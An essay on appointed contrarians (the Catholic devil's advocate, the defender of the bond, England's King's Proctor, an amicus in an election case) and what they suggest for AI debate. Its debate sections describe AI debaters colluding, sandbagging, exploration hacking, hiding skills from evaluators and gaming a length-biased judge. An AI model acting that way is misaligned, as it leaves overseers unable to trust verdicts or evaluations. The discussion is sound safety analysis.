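# Appointed contrarians: from the devil's advocate to court-appointed amici, and what they suggest for AI debate

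## What an appointed contrarian is for

An appointed contrarian has a duty to argue a side because no one else would, whatever they personally believe. The United States Supreme Court named one in a recent case about a federal law that capped what a political party could spend on campaigning in coordination with its own candidates. Two Republican party committees and two Republican politicians sued in 2022, arguing that the caps violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government defended the law in the court of appeals and won. After the change of president in 2025, it dropped that defence and agreed with the challengers, so both sides now wanted the same ruling. On July 1, 2025, in an order in *NRSC v. FEC* (2025), the justices invited Roman Martinez, a Washington lawyer, to argue "in support of the judgment below", meaning the appeals court's decision to uphold the caps. A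 year later, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the Court struck down the caps by six votes to three.

A decision-maker who hears only one side has no good way to tell a strong case from a weak one that nobody has challenged. Some institutions have met this problem often enough to create a permanent office to argue the other side. The best known is the Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, popularly called the devil's advocate, who raised objections to proposed saints. Others give the job to a red team, a group that attacks the organisation's own plans, judgments or defences.

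An appointed contrarian has a duty to argue an assigned side, and that duty stays the same even if their own opinion changes. An ordinary opponent has a stake in the outcome and would argue without an invitation. The election case also had opponents of this kind, since three Democratic party committees asked to join it to defend the caps and the Court let them in. A sincere dissenter argues from belief and can stop when the belief goes. A neutral investigator looks for evidence in both directions and reports the balance, whereas a contrarian makes the case for one side and leaves the weighing to someone else. These roles can overlap, since a lawyer may happen to agree with the side a court assigns.

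### How opposition fails

Opposition can break down in at least three ways, and an appointment deals directly with only one of them.

The simplest reason to appoint a contrarian is that nobody else has an interest in objecting. The people who know a holy person's life best are often admirers, and a stranger gains little by looking for faults. In the election case, the government had an interest in defending the law but then lost that interest. Because the government announced its change of mind, everyone could see that the law lacked a defender, and the justices could appoint one.

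Collusion is harder to see because both opponents are present and appear to be fighting, but they want the same result. Suppose the law lets a couple separate only if one spouse proves a fault that the other denies. If both want to separate, one can make the accusation and the other can deny it feebly, and the court will see what looks like a contest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Parties can collude without an agreement or even a conversation. The survey cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted price-setting algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices high.

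Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and for a contrarian it means leaving out strong objections. A lawyer who dislikes the assigned side can do this alone, by filing a competent brief without its best argument, and the other side may never find out. In AI safety testing, the word usually describes a model that hides a dangerous skill. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy institute, gives the example of a model that underperforms on a test of biological or hacking ability to avoid scrutiny or retraining. A contrarian who is unable to find the strong objections isn't sandbagging, but the judge may see the same transcript in either case.

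A remedy for one of these failures can leave the others in place. Appointing a contrarian ensures that someone is assigned to argue the other side, but the appointee may still make little effort. A prize for winning gives a lazy opponent a reason to work, yet two opponents who can share the prize afterwards have no reason to compete for it. Keeping the two sides apart makes a secret bargain harder but has no effect on a side that is sandbagging on its own. Replacing an opponent may not help either. In experiments with groups of AI agents, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion re-formed around a replacement as long as the incentive for it remained.

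### AI debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people, or other models, judge their answers. This works badly once the answers are too hard for the judge to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the judge. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses.

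In their first example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but can follow them one at a time. The scheme depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, telling the truth is the best way to win.

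Another of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows how a weak judge can check a claim too large to verify directly. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes among the numbers from 0 to 15, when there are really six. Bob asks her to split the count. She says there are four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 upwards, which is wrong, so Bob picks the upper half. They keep splitting whichever half has the false count, and after four splits Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only needs to know that 15 is three times five. For a billion numbers, the same procedure takes about thirty splits.

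Now suppose Bob picks the lower half at the first step. Every count Alice gives from then on is true. The judge sees an orderly debate, confirms the last number, and declares Alice the winner, although her total was false. Bob may have picked that half by agreement with Alice, for private reasons, or by mistake.

The mathematics has the same weak point. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on a question q after Alice has said x and Bob has replied y, where 1 means Alice wins. Alice ought to win if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. The judge sees only one reply and lets it stand for all the others, assuming that Bob chose the most damaging one. Longer debates alternate "there is" and "for every" many times. Irving and colleagues show that, with best play on both sides, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large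 class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. If Bob colludes with Alice or sandbags, the judge can no longer assume that he chose the most damaging reply, and so has no reason to trust the verdict.

The proposal addresses part of this danger. It considers rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejects the idea because the two could then agree on statements that sound consistent and are false. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises a similar but more general worry, that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters act as one agent with its own goal. A zero-sum reward discourages such collusion, but debaters are often two copies of one model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how very similar agents might cooperate without communicating, each reasoning that the other will choose as it does. Sandbagging during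 training, in which a model avoids behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce, is called exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of debaters that fail to use good counterarguments because they do not want humans to know about them.

In the 2018 design by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage over legal argument because nobody has to lie. Many later experimenters assign the sides instead, which makes the debater an appointed contrarian. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may then argue for the true answer without believing it, or for the false answer while convinced it is right. Assigned debaters can also need further instructions to stay opposed.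 In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposite statements to defend and required each copy to keep to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful "might otherwise converge toward a shared position". Even without collusion, such agreement would deprive the judge of the contest that the method depends on.

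There is evidence that competition can help a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. When it also trained as a critic of its own solutions, with the critic's gain equal to the solver's loss, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Trying to win may therefore lead an opponent to mislead the judge.

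Kenton and colleagues could see all this because mathematics problems have an answer key, which they kept out of debate training and used only to measure the results. They list subjective value judgements among the tasks that have no such key. If a question sets the duty to keep a promise against the duty to obey the law, and a critic withholds the best argument for one side, no wrong final answer will reveal the omission, so an observer would have to know the missing argument already. With a proof, an experimenter can insert a false step on purpose and check whether the critic reports it. It isn't obvious how to run that test on a moral argument, because people disagree about what counts as a false step in one. Carro and colleagues, who ran their 2025 debates on subjective questions, could measure which debater persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right. Buhl and colleagues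 leave value judgements out of their safety argument.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Almost nobody has studied appointed contrarians and AI debaters side by side, so the evidence on each comes from different kinds of sources. The evidence on the older offices is mostly historical: rules, correspondence and counts of cases. Historians can use it to establish who held an office, what it required and how often its holder objected, but seldom what would have happened without it. Institutions usually change other things when they abolish an office, so a change in results afterwards may have several causes.

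Court records are richer because they preserve the arguments and the answers to them. In the election case, Martinez, Upshaw and colleagues (2025) began their *Brief for Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae* by asking whether the Court should decide the case at all. Neither the challengers nor the government had much reason to press that point, since both wanted a ruling. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court, discussed the objection over two pages and rejected it. The appointment may not have been why he addressed it, because the Democratic committees raised the same objection and he answered them together with Martinez. The file also doesn't show whether the three dissenters would have voted differently without the brief.

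Case reports, such as an organisation's account of what its red team found, can describe a failure in detail and explain how someone caught it. But organisations choose what to publish, and a red team that held back leaves little to report, so readers can't work out a success rate from published successes.

Experiments give the best evidence about cause because the experimenter can change one condition and hold the others fixed, but they usually have to use small tasks. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and used ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know, giving each debater three turns of at most 100 words. In the main comparison, the share of human judges who picked the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The share did not improve among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead. This is reasonable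 evidence that hearing an opponent helped, but the result may not hold in a dispute lasting months or with a different judge. When AI models judged, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance.

Theory covers cases that no one has yet observed, including debaters far more capable than their judges, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions. The PSPACE result assumes that debaters play optimally. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on assurance that debaters are not holding back during training, and they write that nobody yet knows how to get it. They also found that the practical evidence was limited in 2025, with most experiments using a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple forms of debate.

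## The historical record: the devil's advocate in canonization

The Catholic Church makes a saint in two stages. Beatification gives a dead person the title "blessed" and allows Catholics in a particular place or religious order to venerate them publicly. Canonization extends that veneration to the whole Church. The pope decides at both stages. Candidates are either martyrs, who were killed out of hatred for their faith, or confessors, who died in some other way after a life of great virtue. From 1631 to 1983, the proceedings, which Church lawyers call a cause, had a permanent official opponent, the promoter of the faith.

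### Origins of the office

The idea of a devil's advocate came from criminal law. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, traces it to Pope Innocent III, who around 1200 allowed church judges to open a criminal case because of a widespread rumour, without waiting for an accuser. The judge then had to both draft the accusation and rule on it, and people doubted that he could do both fairly. From the late thirteenth century, church courts used a separate official, the *promotor fiscalis*, to bring the accusation. In 1344 a church council at Noyon, in France, complained of some prosecutors' disproportionate accusations and extravagant costs, and made prosecutors swear to act only with a just cause and certainty of guilt.

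Causes of saints followed much the same procedure, except that the investigators were looking for holiness. By the thirteenth century a candidate's supporters had a regular representative, the postulator, but nobody had the job of opposing him. Cardinals and papal judges considered objections themselves. In 1436, when the Council of Basel discussed the candidate Peter of Luxemburg, a bishop asked to hear from a "procurator of the faith" before the council finished. The title "promoter of the faith" appears in 1519, in a letter from Pope Leo X about the cause of Lorenzo Giustiniani. Leo ordered a local bishop to summon the promoter when witnesses gave evidence.

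Reference works disagree about when the office began because they date different events. Burtsell's *Advocatus Diaboli* (1907) links the promoter of the faith to the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled canonization causes, which it says Pope Sixtus V founded in 1587. Gray dates the founding document to January 1588 and notes that Sixtus did not mention a promoter in it. Over the next few decades the prosecutor usually filled the role, one cause at a time. Pope Urban VIII required written objections in 1630 and appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent promoter in 1631. Catholic Online's *Promotor Fidei* says the office was created on 7 April 1708, but that was when Pope Clement XI began to separate it from the prosecutor's. Papal judges had complained as early as 1567 that an official who punished criminals should not also examine saints.

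### How a cause proceeded

The procedure changed little between Urban VIII's time and 1917, when the Church wrote it into its first Code of Canon Law. Any Catholic could ask a bishop to open a cause, and the bishop could refuse. The petitioner acted through a postulator, who listed the points he hoped to prove and named witnesses to support them.

The local promoter, whom the bishop appointed, then wrote the questions for those witnesses and kept them secret until the hearing. He also called his own witnesses, including people who might speak against the candidate. The postulator could not attend when witnesses testified. The promoter could keep the inquiry open if evidence was missing. He had to be summoned to every session, and according to Burtsell no important step was valid without him.

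The bishop's officials examined the candidate's writings, the candidate's reputation for holiness, and whether anyone had publicly venerated the candidate without permission. Urban VIII had required this last check in 1634. Supporters could hang a portrait with a halo in a church or publish a book of miracles, then cite the resulting devotion as proof that people already considered the candidate a saint.

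The papers then went to Rome. An advocate for the candidate condensed them into a summary and wrote an argument in favour. One of the promoter's deputies compared the summary with the original record, so that the advocate could not leave out anything damaging. The chief promoter in Rome wrote his objections, known as animadversions, and the advocate wrote replies. Cardinals considered both and advised the pope, who decided whether Rome would take up the cause.

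If the pope agreed, a second local investigation began under papal authority. The chief promoter sent sealed questions and appointed two deputies to watch over the hearings. When the results came back, he could object that the investigation had broken the rules. If the case survived his objections, three meetings discussed the candidate's virtues or martyrdom. Officials and expert consultants attended the first, the cardinals joined for the second, and the pope was present at the third. For each meeting the promoter could write new objections, drawing on what people had said at the previous one, and the candidate's advocate could answer again. Those present voted, but the pope could decide as he chose.

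Miracles went through a separate round of objections and replies. For a confessor, the rules required at least two miracles before beatification and two more before canonization (Barro and McCleary, 2011, *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*). In all, the promoter could object in writing at least six times: once to taking up the cause, once to the validity of the investigation, three times on the candidate's life, and at least once on miracles.

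Burtsell writes that the promoter had to prepare all possible arguments against the candidate, "even at times seemingly slight". Canon lawyers disagreed somewhat about how far this duty went. Gray quotes Noval, a commentator on the 1917 code, who thought that a promoter did not have to resist with all his strength and could openly admit facts that the evidence had established. But Noval also wanted promoters to raise slight difficulties on the main questions, because these often turn out to be serious. The code asked promoters to be brief and clear.

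A promoter could also concede the whole case. In 1610, in the cause of Charles Borromeo, Giovanni Battista Spada stated that he had nothing to say against the arguments for canonization, but his statement does not show how hard he had looked for objections.

Gray's main argument for the adversarial method is that a judge who has to build the case both for and against a candidate, and then decide it, is likely to form an early opinion and discount whatever conflicts with it. If two other people build the cases, the judge only has to compare them. Canon lawyers call this exchange between opposing parties the *contradictorium*. Gray's argument is a good reason to have the office, but it doesn't show how often promoters did the job well.

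### Lambertini as promoter

Prospero Lambertini is the best-known holder of the office. He became assistant to the promoter in 1708 and held the main post from 1712 to 1728. He later wrote a multi-volume study of beatification and canonization that guided the Vatican's work for almost two centuries. His two decades of raising objections evidently did not prevent his advancement, since the cardinals elected him pope, as Benedict XIV, in 1740. As pope, he created an official opponent for marriage cases.

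His most stubborn opposition on record concerned a form of worship. In 1727 supporters of devotion to the Sacred Heart of Jesus asked Rome to grant it its own Mass and prayers. The request went to the same Congregation that handled saints, and Lambertini opposed it fiercely. The Holy See (1958), in a tribute to him that draws on a 1918 article in a Catholic journal, recounts that later attempts to sway "the inflexible promoter" failed. The tribute adds that raising every difficulty was his job, so his resistance is better evidence that a promoter could hold out under pressure than of what he personally thought of the devotion. His effect on the result is harder to judge because he did not make the decision.

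Lambertini also found a fault in the test for miracles. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas had defined a miracle as something that exceeded the powers of everything in creation, including invisible beings such as angels. According to Laverda's *Revising the Supernatural*, Lambertini noticed while he was promoter that nobody could tell a cure beyond all created powers from one that was merely beyond physical nature. Doctors might testify that no natural process explained a recovery, but they could not rule out an angel. Applied strictly, this objection would have defeated every claimed miracle, so Lambertini reconsidered what counted as one. An objector who sees many cases may notice a defect in the standard itself, which the supporters of any single candidate have little reason to look for.

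It is hard to say how many causes promoters stopped. In the encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, Molinari writes that supporters had to abandon several promising causes because they could not answer the promoter's objections. He mentions statistics but gives no figures and names no candidates. Even if he is right, some of those causes might have failed anyway once the cardinals read the evidence.

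Molinari also believes that promoters improved the causes that succeeded, because their objections forced supporters to investigate the candidate more thoroughly. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a count of blocked causes understates what the office did. The French nun Thérèse of Lisieux faced such objections before she was canonized. Carmel de Lisieux's *Devil's advocate*, a page from her convent's archive, identifies her promoter as Alexandre Verde. To measure his contribution, a historian would have to compare the file before and after her advocates answered him.

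### The 1983 reform

Pope John Paul II kept the office of promoter of the faith but removed its duty to oppose canonization. The change had developed over half a century, mostly under pressure from historians.

A promoter could ask a witness to explain an answer, or call someone else who remembered things differently. When no living person had known the candidate, the case depended on documents, and interpreting them took a historian's training. In 1930 Pope Pius XI therefore created a historical section in the Congregation of Rites for such cases. Its head, the Relator General, decided whether the documents were complete and could send the postulator to find more without involving the local promoter. The chief promoter could still object to the historians' conclusions. In 1969 Pope Paul VI went further and replaced the two local investigations with one. By then, Gray writes, there was general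 dissatisfaction with the old procedure, which people found cumbersome.

In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) set out the new system and his reasons for it. He recalled that progress in historical studies had already led Pius XI to change the procedure. He cited the needs of experts and bishops' frequent requests for "a simpler process", and he insisted that the investigation remain sound. He also wanted bishops to share more of the work with Rome, in line with the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s.

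Under the new rules a bishop gathers the evidence and sends it to Rome, where officials assign the cause to a relator. The relator works with a collaborator from outside the department to prepare the *positio*, the main file on the candidate's virtues or martyrdom. They must follow "the rules of critical hagiography", which means writing a saint's life as a historian would, by testing the sources. The relator also answers questions from the historical consultants and attends the theologians' meeting as an expert, without a vote. Another relator prepares the file on miracles, and a board of doctors examines claims of healing.

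The promoter now chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report. He and the theologians study the cause beforehand so that they can examine any controversial theological questions thoroughly. His written conclusions go to the cardinals and bishops, whose meeting he attends as an expert without a vote. The head of the department can also appoint a separate promoter for a particular cause. A promoter who sees a serious problem therefore has ways to raise it, but the text no longer requires him to argue against the candidate, and he now votes in a meeting where he would once have been an advocate. Molinari's entry likewise describes the present office as one of oversight without the role of legal adversary. In the bishop's inquiry, an official called the promoter of justice has taken over many of the old local promoter's tasks.

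Practice may have moved further from the old model than John Paul II's text suggests. In that text, the relator prepares the *positio*, but a glossary from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops describes it as the work of the postulator, with help from someone in the Vatican department. If the glossary is accurate, the person responsible for advancing the cause now writes much of the file that the voters read, and a great deal depends on how critically the relator reads the drafts.

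Gray criticises the change in the most detail, although he values the new system's historical methods and its wider use of experts. He argues that the reform substantially weakened the *contradictorium*. His test for any procedure is whether it has one person for the cause, one against it and an impartial judge. The 1983 system has a postulator in favour and many people who judge, but nobody whose duty is to argue against the cause. The relator is supposed to find both favourable and unfavourable evidence, which is close to the internal debate that the adversarial method was meant to replace.

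Defenders of the reform can answer that historians, doctors and theologians now examine the evidence separately, and that the voting consultants are free to vote no. A trained historian may also find problems that a lawyer would miss. For a candidate who died centuries ago, these strengths probably matter more than courtroom argument. They don't fully answer Gray, because an expert who is free to object may still prefer not to. Experiments are needed to show whether objections made from duty improve a decision more than objections made from conviction.

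### Did the reform cause the surge in saints?

Beatifications rose sharply in the late twentieth century, and the loss of the devil's advocate is one possible explanation. Barro and McCleary, who use economic methods to study religion, counted the beatifications of confessors from 1590 to 2009. Popes before John Paul II beatified between zero and two a year. John Paul II beatified twelve a year, and his successor, Benedict XVI, beatified eleven.

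Besides changing the promoter's role, the reform cut the required number of miracles from two or more to one at each stage, and the waiting period after a candidate's death from fifty years to five. Any of these changes could have increased the numbers, as could a pope who wanted more saints.

The timing helps to separate these explanations. Barro and McCleary counted 630 beatifications in all, of which 345 came between 1983 and 2009. John Paul II and Benedict XVI together were responsible for 371. Since 371 minus 345 is 26, John Paul II must have beatified 26 confessors between his election in October 1978 and the end of 1982, before the reform. The same figures give rates for each period:

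| Period | Beatifications of confessors | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1590 to October 1978 | 259 | 0.7 |
| October 1978 to end of 1982 | 26 | 6 |
| 1983 to April 2005 | 293 | 13 |
| April 2005 to end of 2009 | 52 | 11 |

The rate was already about nine times the historical average while the promoter still had his adversarial duties, so the loss of those duties cannot have started the rise. Paul VI's simplification of 1969 does not look like a sufficient cause either, because the rate stayed low for the rest of his reign. A new pope with different aims fits the timing better. However, the rate doubled again after the 1983 reform, which may well have added to a rise already under way.

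The calculation depends on a small number, and the counts differ between versions of the data. *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022), a later paper, gives 287 confessors beatified before John Paul II, while the earlier figures imply 259. That difference of 28 is larger than the 26 beatifications at issue, so the subtraction only makes sense within a single version of the data. A list of beatifications by year would give a firmer answer.

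The shorter waiting period explains little of the rise in beatifications after 1983. Before then, popes sometimes ignored the fifty-year rule, and 37 of 285 beatifications (13%) came within fifty years of the candidate's death. From 1983 to 2009, 54 of 345 did (16%). Without those 54 cases, the later period would still have had nearly eleven beatifications a year. The median gap between death and beatification was also similar, at 88 years for the whole period since 1590 and 86 under John Paul II.

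The lower number of miracles is harder to rule out as an explanation for confessors, since a cause that once waited decades for a second miracle could now go ahead with one. Martyrs offer a partial check, because their numbers also rose and Barro and McCleary describe them as needing no miracle for beatification. The 1917 code, however, listed "signs or miracles" among the points to settle in a martyr's cause, so a more relaxed approach to miracles may have helped martyrs as well. McCleary and Barro found that popes beatified about five martyrs a year up to 1977, compared with 40 a year under John Paul II, 97 under Benedict XVI and 165 under Francis. These averages are volatile because martyrs are often beatified in large groups. Still, the increase in both confessors and martyrs suggests a shared factor, such as papal policy or the simpler procedure.

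Barro and McCleary favour an explanation based on religious competition. They argue that since about 1900 the Church has used new saints to strengthen local Catholic life where Protestant and evangelical churches were gaining ground. John Paul II's choices fit this account reasonably well. He held many ceremonies where the candidates had lived rather than in Rome, and more of the people he beatified came from Latin America and Eastern Europe. Even if competition drove the later rise, a promoter who still actively opposed candidates might have slowed it, though we cannot tell from the counts by how much.

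More saints do not necessarily mean a higher share of mistakes. The number of beatifications depends on how many causes arrive and on how quickly and strictly officials judge them. If bishops send ten times as many equally good candidates, Rome can approve ten times as many without changing the share of errors. A very strict promoter can also cause errors by keeping out people who deserved the title. Barro and McCleary think the jump in the rate suggests "a marked diminution of standards". Standards clearly fell in one sense, since the law requires fewer miracles, but a candidate with one accepted miracle is not necessarily less holy than a candidate with two.

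Estimating an error rate would require an independent way to recognise an unworthy saint. The Church is unlikely to supply one, because it regards canonization as an infallible act of the pope. Historians could partly assess the error rate by sampling causes from before and after 1983, including failed ones, and searching the archives for damaging evidence that nobody raised at the time.

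## The historical record: officials appointed against collusion in marriage cases

Unlike a saint's cause, a marriage case has two parties from the start, but they may collude if both want the marriage to end. The Catholic Church and the English state each appointed an official to oppose ending the marriage, because the spouses might not. The Church's defender of the bond takes part in almost every case, while England's King's Proctor (the Queen's Proctor under a queen) intervenes only when something looks wrong.

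### The defender of the bond

The Catholic Church does not recognise divorce, so a Catholic whose marriage has failed can usually remarry in church only after a church court grants an annulment, a declaration that the marriage was never valid. A court might grant one because a spouse consented out of fear, for instance, or because the spouses were too closely related. For something like fear, the spouses themselves may be the main witnesses.

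Benedict XIV, who had spent years as promoter of the faith, created the defender on 3 November 1741 in the decree *Dei Miseratione*. A Spanish edition of his decrees, *Coleccion en latin y castellano de las bulas*, reprints the text. He had learned that some people were entering a second, third or even fourth marriage while their earlier spouses were still alive. He partly blamed judges who, through ignorance or bad faith, annulled marriages with little or no examination.

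The rest of the blame fell on the spouses. Sometimes only one came to court and won unopposed. Sometimes one attacked the marriage and the other defended it, but nobody appealed once the judge had annulled it. The defending spouse might have changed their mind or run out of money, or the two might have secretly agreed and only pretended to quarrel. From outside, these cases looked much the same, because a court had annulled a marriage and nobody had objected to the annulment. Benedict gave the duty to object to someone whose role did not depend on what either spouse wanted, rather than trying to sort the colluding couples from the poor or discouraged ones.

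Every bishop had to appoint a defender, preferably a clergyman, who was upright and learned in the law. The bishop could remove him for good cause. The defender attended the questioning of witnesses, argued for the marriage in speech and in writing, and produced whatever he thought necessary to uphold it. He swore an oath when he took office and again in each case. If a court acted without summoning him, its proceedings were void, as if it had failed to notify a spouse. New Advent's *Defensor matrimonii*, an encyclopedia entry from 1908, adds that the court had to summon him even when one spouse was already there to defend the marriage. He could read every document in the case and bring in new witnesses at any time.

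The rules on appeals favoured the marriage. The defender had to appeal an annulment even if both spouses accepted it, but had nothing more to do if the judge upheld the marriage and neither spouse appealed. The spouses could remarry only after a second court had also found the marriage invalid. The defender then appealed again only if his conscience required it. New evidence could reopen the case at any time.

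Szuromi (2015), in *The effect of Pope Benedict XIV's canonical works*, writes that Benedict knew two agreeing judgments could still be wrong, but thought them a sufficient basis for a careful decision. Suppose each court wrongly annuls one valid marriage in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both courts would annul only one valid marriage in a hundred. But a second court that reads the same rehearsed testimony is likely to repeat the first court's mistake, so the value of its judgment depends heavily on whether the defender presents anything new. Many higher courts had their own defender. A judge whom Rome named for a single appeal might not, in which case he used the local defender, who could be the same man who had served in the first trial.

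Benedict also foresaw that the defender himself might fail. Under *Dei Miseratione*, if no appeal took place because of the defender's malice, laziness or collusion with the spouses, anyone who remarried had to separate from the new partner and faced the penalties for polygamy. This gave the spouses their own reason to make sure the appeal went ahead.

Some couples soon looked for ways around the new rules. Eighteen months later, in *Nimiam Licentiam*, Benedict XIV complained to the bishops of Poland about agreements that required a spouse who appealed against an annulment to pay the other money. He declared all such agreements void and excommunicated anyone who made one, along with any judge who encouraged it. He also ordered that no Polish annulment could take effect until cardinals in Rome had reviewed both judgments. The agreements would have had little value if defenders always appealed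 and argued well, which suggests that some did not. They may still have been useful against a diligent defender, since a spouse could reveal facts that the defender could not otherwise learn.

Benedict traced much of the trouble in Poland to the weddings. Couples often married before a priest who did not know them, and without the public announcements meant to bring out objections. Some concealed a legal obstacle that could later justify an annulment. A defender can do little about this in court, because the obstacle is real. Benedict therefore told parish priests to question the bride and groom separately before the wedding.

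### The end of the compulsory appeal

The Church relaxed the duty to appeal in stages. According to New Advent, a Vatican decree of 1889, which applied to the whole Church from 1894, excused defenders from appealing in certain cases where indisputable facts proved the marriage invalid. In the 1970s, special norms for the United States allowed further exemptions. *Mitis Iudex Dominus Iesus* (Francis, 2015) ended the general duty. Since 8 December 2015, a single judgment has been enough to annul a marriage if nobody appeals in time. In an ordinary case, the defender may still appeal but no longer has to.

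The reform also created a faster procedure, in which the bishop is the judge. Both spouses must ask for it, or one must ask with the other's consent. They must also have testimony or records that make the invalidity obvious. An official tries to collect the evidence in a single session. The defender then has fifteen days to submit arguments for the marriage, and the bishop must consider them. If he is not convinced that the marriage was invalid, he sends the case to the ordinary procedure.

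Benedict XIV treated agreement between spouses as a warning sign, but the quicker procedure now requires it. Benedict and Francis were not worried about quite the same thing, because spouses can agree openly and still tell the truth. But the 2015 rules also allow the spouses' own statements to count as full proof, unless something else in the case weakens them. If the statements are false, the defender may be the only person present with a duty to look for anything that weakens them. Francis recognised that the faster procedure could endanger the permanence of marriage, and gave this as his reason for making the bishop the judge. Szuromi calls the procedure a novelty compared with the basic idea of *Dei Miseratione*.

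Francis wrote that the new rules favour "not the nullity of marriages, but the speed of processes". As with the number of saints, a rise in annulments after the reform would not by itself mean that a larger share of them were mistaken.

### The King's Proctor

English courts began to grant divorces under an Act of 1857. For decades the usual ground was adultery, so couples who both wanted a divorce could stage evidence of it. *Petitions to the Court* (2022), an article on legal history, describes the "hotel divorce", in which a husband arranged for a chambermaid or other staff member to catch him with a woman. The witness could then testify truthfully without the court learning that the couple had planned the scene.

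Parliament responded with the Matrimonial Causes Act 1860, which split divorce into two rulings and let a government lawyer, the Queen's Proctor, intervene between them. The couple stayed married after the provisional ruling, the decree nisi, until a second ruling, the decree absolute, ended the marriage. The wait between the two was six weeks by the time The National Archives' *HM Procurator General*, a catalogue note on the Proctor's registers, was written. The note explains that he could use the wait to make inquiries if he suspected that the couple had obtained the first decree improperly.

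The *Matrimonial Causes Act 1965*, which restated the older law, also allowed anyone except the spouses to argue against the final decree, because of collusion or because the court had not heard important facts. Under the *Matrimonial Causes Act, 1878*, the court could decide who paid the costs of an intervention, so it was financially safer to give the Proctor the information and let him act than to object in person. Under the *Matrimonial Causes Act 1973*, which is still in force, a judge can send the Proctor the papers in a case and have him hire a barrister to argue any question that needs full argument, even if no one suspects collusion. This makes him an appointed contrarian in the ordinary sense.

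*The King's Proctor*, a 1925 newspaper article on Papers Past, says that the King's Proctor intervened only after an investigation by his staff, who worked in all parts of the country. He then had to set out his allegations in a formal plea and call on the spouses to show why the decree should stand. If they did not reply, the court could cancel the decree without hearing evidence, under a rule dating back to at least 1865.

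The best count of interventions comes from UK Parliament (1946), where the Attorney General said that the Proctor had intervened in 161 cases between January 1938 and February 1946, or about twenty a year, and that 16 of them were still undecided. *Civil way* (2007), a column in New Law Journal, put his later workload at about 100 investigations a year. The two figures are not comparable because many investigations may end without an intervention.

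By then his work had changed. The column gives the example of three provisional decrees that a judge cancelled in 1984 because the petitioners had sworn falsely that they and their spouses were living apart. Counsel's *Baron v Baron and other cases* summarises a more recent group of cases, in which he had three of four divorces set aside because the petitions broke a statutory rule against applying in the first year of marriage, a defect that did not depend on whether the couples had colluded.

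### Fraud across many courts

The Proctor's largest modern intervention concerned 180 divorce petitions, filed between August 2010 and February 2012 as part of a fraud that began in Italy. An English court can hear a divorce only if the couple has a sufficient connection with the country, and these petitions gave false information about that connection. They went to 137 county courts, so most courts can have seen only one or two. Herring's *The divorce debacle* quotes the judge, Sir James Munby, describing a conspiracy "on an almost industrial scale". In *Rapisarda v Colladon* (2014), Munby granted the Proctor's application, dismissed the petitions and set aside the decrees as void for fraud, as New Law Journal's *Divorce* (2014) reports.

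The husband and wife who gave the case its name had no dispute by the time they reached court. One barrister represented them both, according to ICLR's *In re 180 Irregular Divorces* (2014), which reports an earlier ruling in the same proceedings.

Munby (2017), in *Grasso v Naik (twenty-one irregular divorces)*, dealt with a smaller fraud in more detail. A disbarred barrister had organised the petitions, which dated from 2006 to 2015. In each, at least one partner claimed to live at one of two addresses on the same street in west London. A handwriting expert examined fifteen of the files and found conclusive evidence in nine that the former barrister had written on both sides' papers, so he had prepared both the petition and the reply.

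These frauds did not necessarily involve collusion between spouses. One woman in the 2017 case said she did not recall signing her petition and that the signature did not look like hers, and Munby found that someone had forged it. Eleven of the 21 petitions had already led to final decrees, and Munby set all eleven aside. A decree obtained by this kind of fraud is void even if either spouse has since remarried or had a child, so discovering the fraud late can hurt people who knew nothing about it.

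### A permanent opponent or an occasional one

The defender of the bond takes part automatically, so nobody has to suspect collusion first. A couple with a consistent false story still faces scrutiny from someone who can attend the questioning and read the whole file. The drawback is that even cases where both spouses are honest require an extra official and, until 2015, usually required a second hearing.

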